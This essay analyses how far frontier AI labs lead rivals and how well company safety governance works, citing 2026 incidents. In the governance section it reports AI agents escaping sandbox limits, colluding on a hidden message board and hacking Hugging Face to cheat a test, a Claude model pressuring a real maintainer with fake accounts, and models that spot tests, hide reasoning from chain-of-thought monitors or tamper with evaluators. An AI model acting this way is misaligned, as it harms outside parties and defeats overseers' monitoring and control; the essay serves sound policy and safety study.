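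The answer also depends on the skill being measured. Lee found that GPT-6 Astra led in mathematics, with 170, but scored 164 in software engineering against Fable 5.1's 167. AI research is largely software work, so the company at the top of a general index may not have the best research tool. A high score also does not guarantee useful work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch's office, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

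Some observers think the field has narrowed to two companies. Alberto, who writes the newsletter *The Algorithmic Bridge*, argued in September that others would struggle to catch OpenAI and Anthropic. Google took first place on Artificial Analysis' index within weeks, but didn't hold it for long.

### Converting points into months

*The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 gave Fable 5.2 an index score of 174 and GPT-6 Astra, the previous record holder, 169. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a five-point lead equals about 4.3 months of progress. If progress doubled to 28 points a year, a rival 4.3 months behind would trail by 10 points. By the rule of thumb from the index's launch, every five points double the length of the tasks a model can handle, so the leader's model could then handle tasks four times as long as the rival's, rather than twice as long.

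Converting score gaps into months gives only a rough estimate. By 17 November, eight days after Anthropic released Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it. OpenAI closed a four-month gap that quickly because it already had a stronger model nearly ready, and the gap between released models changes with each company's launch dates. A three-point error in a score also shifts the estimate by more than two and a half months at the average pace of progress. Epoch recalculates all scores as new results arrive, and GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 166 to 169 between two of Epoch's publications.

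A lead measured in points may not match the same lead measured in months. Epoch AI found that open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, trailed the best closed models in early 2026 by an average of four months, or 8 points. At 14 points a year, 8 points would be nearly seven months. Scores jump when a company releases a model and stay flat in between, so no fixed rate converts points to months for every pair of models.

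### Chinese and open-weight models

The lag of open-weight models differs from the lag of Chinese models, though people often treat them as one number because most of the best open models are Chinese. Alibaba has kept some of its strongest models closed, and Amazon's open model, Ergo, is American.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the shortest recent estimate of how far open models trail closed ones. It counts the days since a publicly available closed model first reached the open model's score on Artificial Analysis' Progress Index, which keeps one scale over time. On 3 December the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and Ergo was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. It then grew by a day every day, because it is counted from the fixed date when a closed model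 first reached Kimi's score. An estimate made just after a big open release will therefore show a smaller lag than one made just before the next.

Trends in how far open models lag the frontier have misled people. Using Artificial Analysis scores, yaroslavvb found in *How far behind is open-source AI?* that the lag peaked at about ten months in December 2024 and fell to between 2 and 3.5 months by mid-2026. Dborin used the same kind of comparison in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* to forecast when open models would reach the frontier, but Raschka measured a lag of three months on the day Dborin chose. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026, so by that measure the gap had stopped closing.

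Other estimates are longer, mostly because they use different tests. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on those with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private ones. Developers can tune a model to public tests, and Epoch sees some evidence that open-weight developers do so more aggressively. According to 4o4-ai's summary of his views, the researcher Nathan Lambert finds closed models more robust and useful than open ones with similar scores. These differences can change estimates substantially. Raschka puts Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, 95 days behind at release, while Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, discounted its test results and guessed six months.

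The gap also varies by skill. In October, Epoch estimated that open models were six to seven months behind the frontier in cybersecurity, based on GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute found a gap of four to seven months for slightly older open models, and six to ten months through most of 2025.

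Anthropic's executives have estimated how far behind China as a whole is. In July Tarun Chhabra, the company's head of national security policy, put the gap at six to nine months, as Seth (2026) reported in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*. That falls within the six to 12 months in Amodei's November essay. Anthropic's staff can compare Chinese models with internal ones that nobody else has seen, which would lengthen their estimates. The company also has an interest in the figure, because it campaigns for tighter controls on chip exports to China. Still, Epoch independently found a similar average lag of seven months for Chinese models since 2023, according to Hacker News' *Chinese AI models have lagged the US frontier by 7 months*.

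The longer estimates of the lead, though still under a year, are probably the better guide, because a power to slow the leader would have to deal with what models can do in practice, including research.

### What closes the gaps

Many companies stay within months of the leader despite having far less money. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that a method of catching up narrows the gap only if it helps followers more than it helps the leader. The premise of a self-reinforcing lead depends heavily on whether such a method would still work against a company that kept its best models internal.

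Publishing methods helps rivals catch up, because they can copy a technique once they understand it. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. DeepSeek published R1 four months after OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, according to Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models*. Sometimes companies put effort into something just because they learn that it is possible. But leaders also read their followers' papers, and a rival that understood a new method on the day of its release might still need three months to train a model with it. If leaders kept their methods secret, rivals would learn only that a result was possible, as when Anthropic made public a proof that an internal model had found.

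**Staff who move.** Researchers know things their employers never publish, including how internal models work, so this channel would survive better. Researchers move in both directions. According to Epoch AI, junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek after adjusting for living costs, and most Chinese researchers who go to American institutions stay there. A leader can also limit what each employee knows. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic plans to move more of its research into restricted computing environments to protect what it calls algorithmic secrets.

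A company can train its model on a rival's outputs, a method called distillation. It sends the rival's model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers, which is cheaper than learning by trial and error what a good answer looks like. DeepSeek did this with its own model, R1. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on R1's outputs scored 72.6 percent on AIME, a mathematics competition, compared with 79.8 percent for R1. A version with 1.5 billion parameters scored 28.9 percent.

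Epoch guesses that distillation (training a model on another model's output) lets a company reach broadly similar ability with several times less computing power. About 4 billion tokens of output can be enough to distil R1, and Epoch reports that the Chinese company MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. Distillation has limits, because learning to reason across many kinds of task usually takes large-scale trial and error by the model itself.

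Chhabra accused virtually all of China's leading developers of distilling American models, and said the United States might be 12 to 18 months ahead if they hadn't. By those figures, distillation has halved the lead. But nobody can check what would have happened without distillation, and Mowshowitz thinks it explains some of Kimi K3's strength but nowhere near all of it.

If a leader kept its best model internal, rivals could not distil it because they could not query it. They could still distil the leader's latest model on sale, which would bring them closer to the released frontier but not to the internal one. Companies can also release a model to selected customers only. OpenAI offers its GPT-6 Cyber model only to approved security customers, according to PYMNTS.

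A rival that stole a model's weights would immediately catch up to that model, but it would need enough chips to run it and might not know how to build the next one. Keeping a model internal does not prevent theft, and a larger lead gives rivals more to gain from stealing. Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, and Amodei considers that number typical of what AI is uncovering across the industry. A government that relied on theft to keep leads short would be relying on the companies with the worst security and the rivals with the fewest scruples.

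**Open weights.** When a developer publishes its weights, everyone behind it can start from the same model. After DeepSeek released R1, several other Chinese companies published their weights too. Such releases would continue even if the leader became secretive, because followers publish most of the open models. But open weights mainly help weaker companies catch up to the best open developer, and don't by themselves let anyone surpass it. The supply of open models is also uncertain. Meta once championed them and later moved away from them, while Baidu moved toward them.

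**Rivals may have more computing power.** A company with worse methods than the leader may still have more chips, and it can use them without access to the leader's models. Epoch AI considers computing power the biggest factor in who can compete at the frontier. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on it as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined. But more computing power does not guarantee a better model. Epoch speculatively estimates that xAI used more than seven times as much to train Grok 4 as OpenAI used for GPT-5, yet Grok 4 scored about three points lower. Secrecy would affect this way of catching up less than any other, as long as the leader did not also have the most chips.

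**Diminishing returns.** In the two-company model, the leader's proportional advantage shrinks if progress gets harder as capability rises, no matter how secretive the leader is. The evidence that progress is getting harder is weak so far. Epoch's best score rose in a straight line after September 2024, and METR's study of Anthropic suggests progress has accelerated since then.

### Whether computing power limits automated research

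A better model helps its owner most if AI labour can speed up research without a matching increase in chips. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. The table uses economists' standard formula (a constant-elasticity production function) and assumes that labour and computing power are equally important at the start. It then holds computing power for experiments fixed while AI supplies more research labour.

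| Elasticity of substitution | Speed-up from 100 times the labour | Speed-up from unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0.83 | 6 times | 32 times |
| 1 | 10 times | No limit |

Cotra's calculation from METR's results used the bottom row. If the top row is right, a company could run a million AI researchers around the clock and still only double its research speed, because they would spend most of their time waiting for experiments.

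Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In their basic model, each input could readily replace the other. When they accounted for frontier experiments growing along with frontier models, the inputs became complements, so more of one was of little use without more of the other. There is not yet enough data to tell which model is right.

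The best argument for a tight limit is that researchers cannot tell which ideas matter without large experiments. Some improvements, including the Transformer design behind today's language models, save more computing power in larger training runs, so a small test can understate them and may make a worse idea look better. According to Epoch AI, frontier companies use more of their computing power for experiments than for anything else. They would have little reason to do so if their excellent researchers could work out the results by reasoning alone. AI systems doing research would face the same problem.

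However, more and better labour can help a company learn more from each chip. AI can speed up experiments, as Claude did when it made Anthropic's training code faster, choose tests more carefully, and stop failing runs early. Companies short of chips have already had to work this way. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with about a tenth of the computing power OpenAI used for o1, although its figure for o1 is a guess. Lambert was surprised that the best closed developers had not pulled further ahead of open ones, given their much greater computing power for training and research.

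That surprise is evidence against the tightest version of the limit, but it is weaker than it looks. DeepSeek and Moonshot were mostly following a path that others had shown to work, which takes fewer experiments than discovering one, as a leader must. A limit somewhere between the top and bottom rows fits both the followers' success with few chips and the fact that leaders still want to run more experiments.

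If chips tightly limit research, a better model speeds up the leader only a little, and a rival with more chips can overtake it even if the leader keeps its model internal. If they don't, the better model matters much more, and keeping it internal protects the leader's advantage. In April 2026, Epoch expected companies with more computing power to increasingly use it to run AI systems that do research, which could widen capability gaps even if the gap in chips stayed the same.

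### What public indexes miss

All the scores above come from models that people outside the company could test. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, according to an interview in the newsletter ChinaTalk, and released it seven months later. Claude 3 Opus matched GPT-4 about 18 months after GPT-4's training ended. The true lead could have been longer or shorter than the 11.6 months between the two releases, depending on how long Anthropic had Claude 3 Opus before releasing it.

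The latest comparison has the same problem. Mowshowitz explains in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that METR's estimate of faster research at Anthropic concerned a newer model than the one behind Fable 5.2, though he judges the two reasonably close in capability. So when Epoch rated Fable 5.2 level with GPT-6.2 Astra, Anthropic was already working with a newer model. OpenAI also has stronger internal models. Nobody has published a comparison of the two companies' best systems, and one company's could be far ahead even though their released models are tied.

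Most of the record also dates from before AI did much of the research. Of the 11 changes of leader on Epoch's index, six came in the 31 months to October 2025 and five in the next 13 months, when METR found Anthropic speeding up. These more frequent changes count against the idea that a lead reinforces itself at today's level of automation. But people still supervised the work in those 13 months, and the leaders kept selling models that rivals could study and distil. The record therefore provides little evidence about a leader that automates most of its research and sells only its second-best model.

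## When a company's own safety governance fails

If the leading company keeps its best model internal, outsiders depend on that company's judgement of whether the model is safe. The case for government intervention assumes that this judgement can fail and that nobody else will correct it. Many incidents in 2026 seem to confirm this, but people use "safety failure" for very different events, some of which suggest that a company's controls work.

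### Four events that people call safety failures

A failure of safety governance can mean that a model misbehaved in a test, that a safeguard failed and people outside the company were harmed, that the company broke or weakened one of its own rules, or that nobody inside it had the power or the evidence to stop a launch.

| Event | When it shows failed governance |
|---|---|
| A model misbehaves in a test | When the company ignores the result or runs the test carelessly |
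| A safeguard fails and outsiders suffer | When the company had warning, left a safeguard off without good reason, or took long to notice |
| A company breaks or weakens its own rule | Always if it breaks the rule; if it weakens the rule, when the limit was about to cost it something |
| Nobody inside can stop a launch | Always, even if the model turns out to be harmless |

Companies test their models to find bad behaviour before it causes harm, so an alarming result often means that the test worked. The company that tests most thoroughly will also find the most problems. If a government treated every such result as a failure, companies would have a reason to stop looking.

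Harm to outsiders is more serious, but careful organisations have accidents too, so the company's warnings and its response matter as much as the damage. Weakened rules are also hard to judge, because a rule written for 2023's models may be wrong for 2026's.

The most basic defect in a company's safety governance is that nobody can stop a launch. It is also the hardest defect to see from outside, because a company could release ten models this way and avoid harm each time only by luck.

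### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face began during a test in July 2026, when OpenAI was measuring how well several models could break into software. OpenAI meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents running mainly on an unreleased research model got around both restrictions, set up a shared message board and broke into Hugging Face's systems to try to cheat on the test. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were from that unsolved group. Some agents recognised that the attack was wrong and refused to join in.

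METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that there were about 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 of which took part in the attack. People had previously thought one or two agents were responsible, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The agents gained nothing from the attack, because they were trying to defeat a check that OpenAI's scoring system did not include.

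OpenAI already had automated monitors that could have caught the agents. These monitors read the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes down as it works, in many of the company's training runs and in most of its staff's use of coding agents, but OpenAI did not run them on these tests. It later found that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI had also left off the protections included in customers' versions, which can make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in this test. A company has good reason to leave off those protections when it needs to measure what a model can do without a filter blocking it, but this doesn't justify leaving off monitoring, which can be done without restraining the model.

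The company also had warnings. In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not know the significance of what the team had seen. The security team closed one route and rebuilt the affected server, which happened to erase the board. The tests then resumed, and by 8 July the agents had built another board.

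Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. It published a notice on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* cites sources who told Reuters that OpenAI did not know what had happened until the attack was over.

On these facts, OpenAI's governance failed. It had the right tool and the right warning, but neither reached the people running the tests. OpenAI concedes much of this. It accepts that it should have responded faster to some early signals, and it promises clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. The company now expects staff who receive the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

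Almost everything known about the governance failure comes from OpenAI. Three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at the company and studied about 1,300 records of agents' work. OpenAI limited the investigation to the agents' behaviour, leaving out the earlier incidents in training, the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems and the company's response. It could also remove non-public information. METR used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It praised the company for inviting it back twice and for supplying more data when METR pointed out gaps. METR stands by its conclusions, but it admitted that worry about discouraging other developers from inviting investigators affected some of its drafting choices.

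### Claude and other companies' models

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, had its own incident with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. It asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes how, in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. According to the institute, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, though no harm resulted.

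The result is strong evidence of a badly behaved model. When the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test, the model attacked just as often. But the result is weak evidence about Anthropic's governance, because the institute ran the test and deliberately left internet access on, which was its usual practice at the time and has since changed. Anthropic did not play the result down, and called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

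Anthropic's governance looks worse in four other incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during hacking tests. An outside company had built the tests, and a configuration error connected the models to the internet although they had been told they had no access to it. In one case, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research*, an early model gained administrator access with a password it had found, changed system settings and looked at a person's private information.

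One of the four incidents happened in January, and Anthropic did not find it until August. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company's first search, of about 141,000 records, had missed some tests with internet access. Staff came across those tests while gathering records to share with METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

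Anthropic at first told Congress that the incidents were best explained by the configuration error and did not show that Claude had bad aims. According to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the company later retreated from that position. The original excuse would not help Anthropic much even if it were right, because the fault would then lie with people who did not know for months that their hacking tests were connected to the internet.

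Another lapse at Anthropic involved a missing safeguard rather than a misbehaving model. Since May 2025 the company has used filters to stop Claude from helping anyone build a biological weapon, but The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that they did not run on contractors' conversations until April 2026. Anthropic disclosed the gap itself. Still, eleven months without a safeguard that the company considers essential is better evidence of weak governance than any test result, whether or not a contractor exploited the gap.

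The best-documented cases concern OpenAI and Anthropic, but they are not necessarily the most careless developers, because the number of known incidents depends partly on how hard a company searches and how much it publishes. Google and Meta also let METR assess the risks from agents used inside their companies for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, and The Decoder reports that METR found dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies. xAI did not take part.

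### Rules that companies loosen

AI companies have mostly governed themselves through written frameworks that set out which safeguards a model needs at each level of ability. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and promised in it to define the fourth level of safeguards before any model reached the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under third-level safeguards without having defined the fourth level in the promised detail, as Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported. Anthropic replied that the 2023 text was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. The revision was public, but Anthropic's main list of changes did not mention that the promise had been removed.

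A larger change followed in February 2026, when the third version of the policy dropped Anthropic's commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about the risks. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, listed this among the ways Anthropic had fallen short of its principles, along with a second, weaker framework that contains nothing binding on internal use. Dario Amodei answered Calvin at length and, by Mowshowitz's account, defended both changes as necessary for flexibility.

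Anthropic's defence has some force. A promise to stop alone might hand the lead to a company with worse controls, and a promise that nobody expects a company to keep is worth little. Anthropic also broke no rule by changing its commitment, since its policy allows changes that the chief executive proposes and the board approves. But the old commitment mattered because it would have applied even when stopping hurt the company. It was also the one limit that did not depend on rivals, and a company that will stop only when they do has given it up.

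Since the February change, Anthropic has also revised its thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) lists both changes. The revised thresholds may be better than the old ones, but the company still writes them, measures its own models against them and decides when it has reached one, regardless of what METR or another outsider suspects.

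OpenAI's framework contains a different kind of loophole. Podcast host Rodriguez (2026) points out that it lets OpenAI relax its own requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. When OpenAI announced the clause in April 2025, it said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly admit that it was adjusting its rules, and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. OpenAI itself decides whether it has met these conditions.

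The clause makes some sense for misuse, because refusing to help with a cyberattack protects fewer people if anyone can already get that help from a rival's model. It makes much less sense for loss of control, because one company's escaped agents do not make another's any less dangerous. And if every company adopted such a clause, the least careful developer could lower the standard for all of them.

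### Launching without enough evidence

According to Rodriguez, outside testers told OpenAI that they could not determine whether GPT-6 Astra was safe. They found that Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, so its good behaviour in the tests proved little. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when they told it that someone was reading its chain of thought. OpenAI released Astra anyway in September 2026 and called it the most intelligent and aligned model in the world.

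OpenAI had also prepared for the launch by announcing in August that it was strengthening its safeguards because of Astra's abilities, and that it would monitor the chain of thought whenever models of that class used tools. But this monitoring is less useful for a model that writes a shorter chain of thought when it detects that it is being monitored.

An inconclusive test does not show that a model is dangerous, and a company that waited for certainty would never release anything. But these tests were inconclusive because the model was good at recognising them, and more capable models will probably be better at it. If a company treats unclear results as permission to launch, its tests will stop fewer launches as its models become more dangerous. Staff who want to delay a launch will have no evidence to point to, which will make it nearly impossible to stop.

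David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI published with its major launches, including Astra, resigned this autumn. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, he wrote that AI companies are not being nearly careful enough and that better rules will not fix this without a change in culture.

METR found a similar lack of evidence at Anthropic. In August the company had raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". In METR's October assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, but mainly because July's models were not capable enough to do great harm, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far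 from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review was light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto the review but removed nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues did not change their conclusions. Their reasoning is more troubling than their verdict, because safety that depends on a model's limits lasts only until a more capable model arrives. Two weeks later, METR reported that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed.

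Some staff at both companies think that point has arrived. Mills's sources said in November that the strongest internal models could not be safely released, and that these models sometimes hid their reasoning or gave their monitors false explanations. Several employees thought executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, and some feared executives would choose profit over safety. The sources are anonymous, and about two dozen people may not be typical of two large companies. But many of them have direct knowledge of the models, and neither company denied that its models were hard to control. OpenAI replied that new safety requirements might slow its releases, and Anthropic acknowledged that the hardest safety work was still to come.

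Those employees were also debating whether to keep the strongest models for internal use only. That would protect customers and prevent some misuse, but Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran mainly on a model that OpenAI never intended to release. A company that controls only its launches can still lose control of a model it hasn't released.

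### Companies that did stop

Both companies have also slowed down at some disadvantage to themselves. In July, OpenAI took an internal model offline after the model got around its restrictions, and used the time to build new safeguards. The model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. An OpenAI employee quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems* said that the model was well loved and that removing it hurt the company's own research. OpenAI published a candid account of the problem.

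After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI locked away the weights of the model mainly responsible and moved staff to security and alignment. It also paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training in which models learn by trial and error, on its newest models intended for release. In late August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while the company used smaller runs to test whether the new safeguards worked.

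Anthropic had a Mythos-class model in February but did not make one generally available until June, when it had stronger protections against hacking. Amodei believes the company gave up a good part of a lead of several months by waiting. On 30 November he announced that the company had paused general releases of new advanced models and moved the start of pretraining for its next one from November to January. Scripps News reports that Anthropic will use the extra six weeks to move technical staff to safety, security and alignment and to set up computing systems that better protect its model weights from theft.

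These decisions are hard to dismiss as publicity. OpenAI's pause delayed its most important research, and Anthropic announced its delay eleven days after listing on the stock market, when new shareholders were watching closely.

But the pauses do not show that a company would slow down against its leaders' wishes. If a rule had forced the pauses, the companies could have named the rule and the evidence needed to satisfy it. OpenAI came closer to this by tying its largest run to further evidence of alignment, although it would judge that evidence itself. Anthropic set a date, and because no incident had prompted its delay, it had no particular problem to solve before January.

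So the pauses are evidence of good judgement more than of sound governance. A chief executive with the discretion to pause can also resume early, and a successor might never pause. The commitment that Anthropic dropped in February would have removed some of that discretion, and the company's leaders can now choose whether to do what it required.

### Whether anyone else would correct a failure

Customers do get companies to fix failures that they experience. In spring 2025 an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made it agree with almost anything users wrote, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. The attack on Hugging Face gave customers much less reason to complain because, according to OpenAI, it did not affect their data or interrupt any product.

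Customers can also push companies toward less safe models. The Korea Times' *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier* (2026) argues that companies train models to win users' approval and complete as many tasks as possible, which encourages the models to flatter and cheat. Amodei says that his own company's filters against biological weapons also block much legitimate research. Biologists joke about Anthropic's filters, and competitors advertise that their models are more permissive, so the safeguard puts Anthropic at a disadvantage with customers.

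Anthropic disclosed in its stock market filing of 26 October that its monitoring did not cover every use of its models, and that models, including its own, had tried to interfere with the systems that evaluate them. Investors still valued the company at $2 trillion on its first day of trading. The share price later fell by about a third, and on the morning of Mills's report it dropped below the price at which Anthropic had first sold its shares, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. Nobody has shown that the report caused the drop, and AI shares in general were falling at about that time.

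A stock market listing makes it harder for a company to hide bad news, because it can face penalties for misleading its shareholders. But share prices reflect losses to the company rather than losses to everyone else. Suppose an accident has a 1 percent chance of happening and would cost the world $10 trillion. The expected cost is $100 billion. Shareholders in a company worth $1.3 trillion can lose at most $1.3 trillion, so their expected loss is at most $13 billion. Even perfectly informed investors would pay for only a small part of the caution the public would want.

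Legal liability has the same limit, because courts cannot collect more than a company has. It works better for moderate harm to a victim who can prove it and wants to sue. Hugging Face looked like such a victim, and it reported the intrusion to the police before it knew the source. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, then said he saw no malicious intent on OpenAI's part (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). Criminal laws against hacking generally require someone to have intended the break-in, and here no person did. Hugging Face could still bring a civil claim for carelessness, but it would have to be willing to sue one of the most important companies in its industry. Near misses like the one at the UK institute cause almost no harm for courts to compensate.

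A board can dismiss a chief executive, which neither customers nor courts can do. OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Almost all of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, the company's largest investor, which had offered to hire them. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had voted against him left. A law firm's review later found that the cause was a breakdown in trust, not a concern about product safety. Even so, the episode shows that a board's legal power may be useless when employees and investors side with the executive. The board also lacked information. Helen Toner, one of the departing directors, said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter.

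OpenAI has since given a board committee on safety and security the authority to delay releases. According to Fortune (2026), that committee oversaw the company's review of the attack on Hugging Face. But that authority could hardly have prevented the attack, because OpenAI had no plan to release the model, and the warnings from May had not even reached the managers dealing with the outage in July.

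Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, which it describes as independent and which has the right to appoint directors. Under the company's documents, the Trust was to choose three of five directors by November 2024, but six months later Obsolete found only four directors on Anthropic's website. The Trust can also request an outside review of the company's risk reports. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it did not do so for the August report, and he thinks it should at least do so next time. Anthropic itself arranged METR's reviews.

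Employees have probably been the most effective critics so far. Amodei called for pacing within days of Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, and Mowshowitz believes Coxon's departure led others to speak up. Staff know about internal models and are hard for a company to do without. But in 2023 OpenAI's staff used the same power to defeat the board, and employees whose shares may be worth millions have a reason to want the next launch.

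Outside evaluators have also changed what companies do. METR criticised Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, expected the company to revise the public version, and reviewed the planned changes. Anthropic discovered its fourth hacking incident while preparing data for METR. But evaluators can examine only what a company agrees to show them, and no company has to invite them. According to Axios, Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accused OpenAI of working to weaken or defeat state proposals for compulsory audits. Dean Ball told Axios in September that neither OpenAI nor other companies had a formal policy for reporting serious incidents to the public, and that he wanted OpenAI to have one.

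## Whether slowing the leader would make AI safer

A company that is ahead has time to be careful. If its nearest rival needs four months to catch up, it can spend three months testing a model, repairing its monitoring or securing its weights, and still be in front. It wouldn't have that time in a close race. The strongest objection to a leader-only rule, which restricts the company in front but not its rivals, is that it could take away this time by narrowing the lead.

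Suppose a government makes this leader wait three months before developing its next model, while every other company continues at the same pace. The leader is one month ahead when the wait ends. It can do safety work during the wait, but afterward it can pause for only a month to fix the next problem before it loses its lead. If the wait lasts six months, the rival catches up after four and is two months ahead by the end. The most advanced AI is then developed under the rival's safety standard, and if that standard is lower, the rule has probably made AI more dangerous.

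A leader-only rule also delays the frontier less than it seems to. The three-month wait delays every later frontier advance by three months, but the six-month wait delays them by only four, because the rival takes the lead after that. A two-year wait would also delay them by only four months. Delaying one company cannot hold back the frontier for longer than that company's calendar lead, unless rivals depend on the leader's models for their own progress.

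Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if companies spent it on alignment. In his view, a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how AI goes wrong. Leads are three or four months, so slowing a single company could provide only a fraction of the time he has in mind.

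Officials would also have to know how long the lead is, and Epoch AI's scores are too uncertain to measure it precisely. A lead that looks like four months could be one and a half, in which case a three-month wait would put the company behind.

### A race with one finish

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) was the first paper to formally model the trade-off between speed and safety. In the model, several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability c, between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI works with probability s, where s is the winning team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster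 at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams, so when e is 1 a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

When all the teams know one another's capabilities, the most capable team wins, and its safety depends on its lead over the second team, Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower's expected payoff from losing is s(1 − e). Its payoff from winning is at most s − Δ, because it must cut its own safety below that level to win. The two payoffs are equal when s = Δ/e, which is the highest safety level the leader can choose without tempting the follower to overtake, up to a maximum of 1.

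At full enmity, a margin of 0.4 therefore allows a safety level of 0.4. A rule that cut the margin to 0.1 would also cut safety to 0.1 and raise the chance of disaster from 60 to 90 percent.

Armstrong and colleagues' formulas also show how the chance of disaster depends on the number of teams, what they know and µ. When µ is higher, skill matters more and cutting corners matters less. The table assumes full enmity.

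| What the teams know | Two teams, µ = 1 | Five teams, µ = 1 | Two teams, µ = 2 | Five teams, µ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 67% | 83% | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger, because the winner is more likely to have a rival close behind. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. Then only weak teams take large risks, and they seldom win against many others. The danger is lowest when no team knows any team's capability, even its own, because a team that knows a rival is just behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead.

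The model leaves out too much for its percentages to be forecasts. It assumes that each team chooses its precautions once and that the race ends with the first AI. It also assumes that a disaster harms every team equally, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out, and that no team hates a rival enough to prefer a disaster to the rival's success. In the model, the leader can use its lead only to improve safety.

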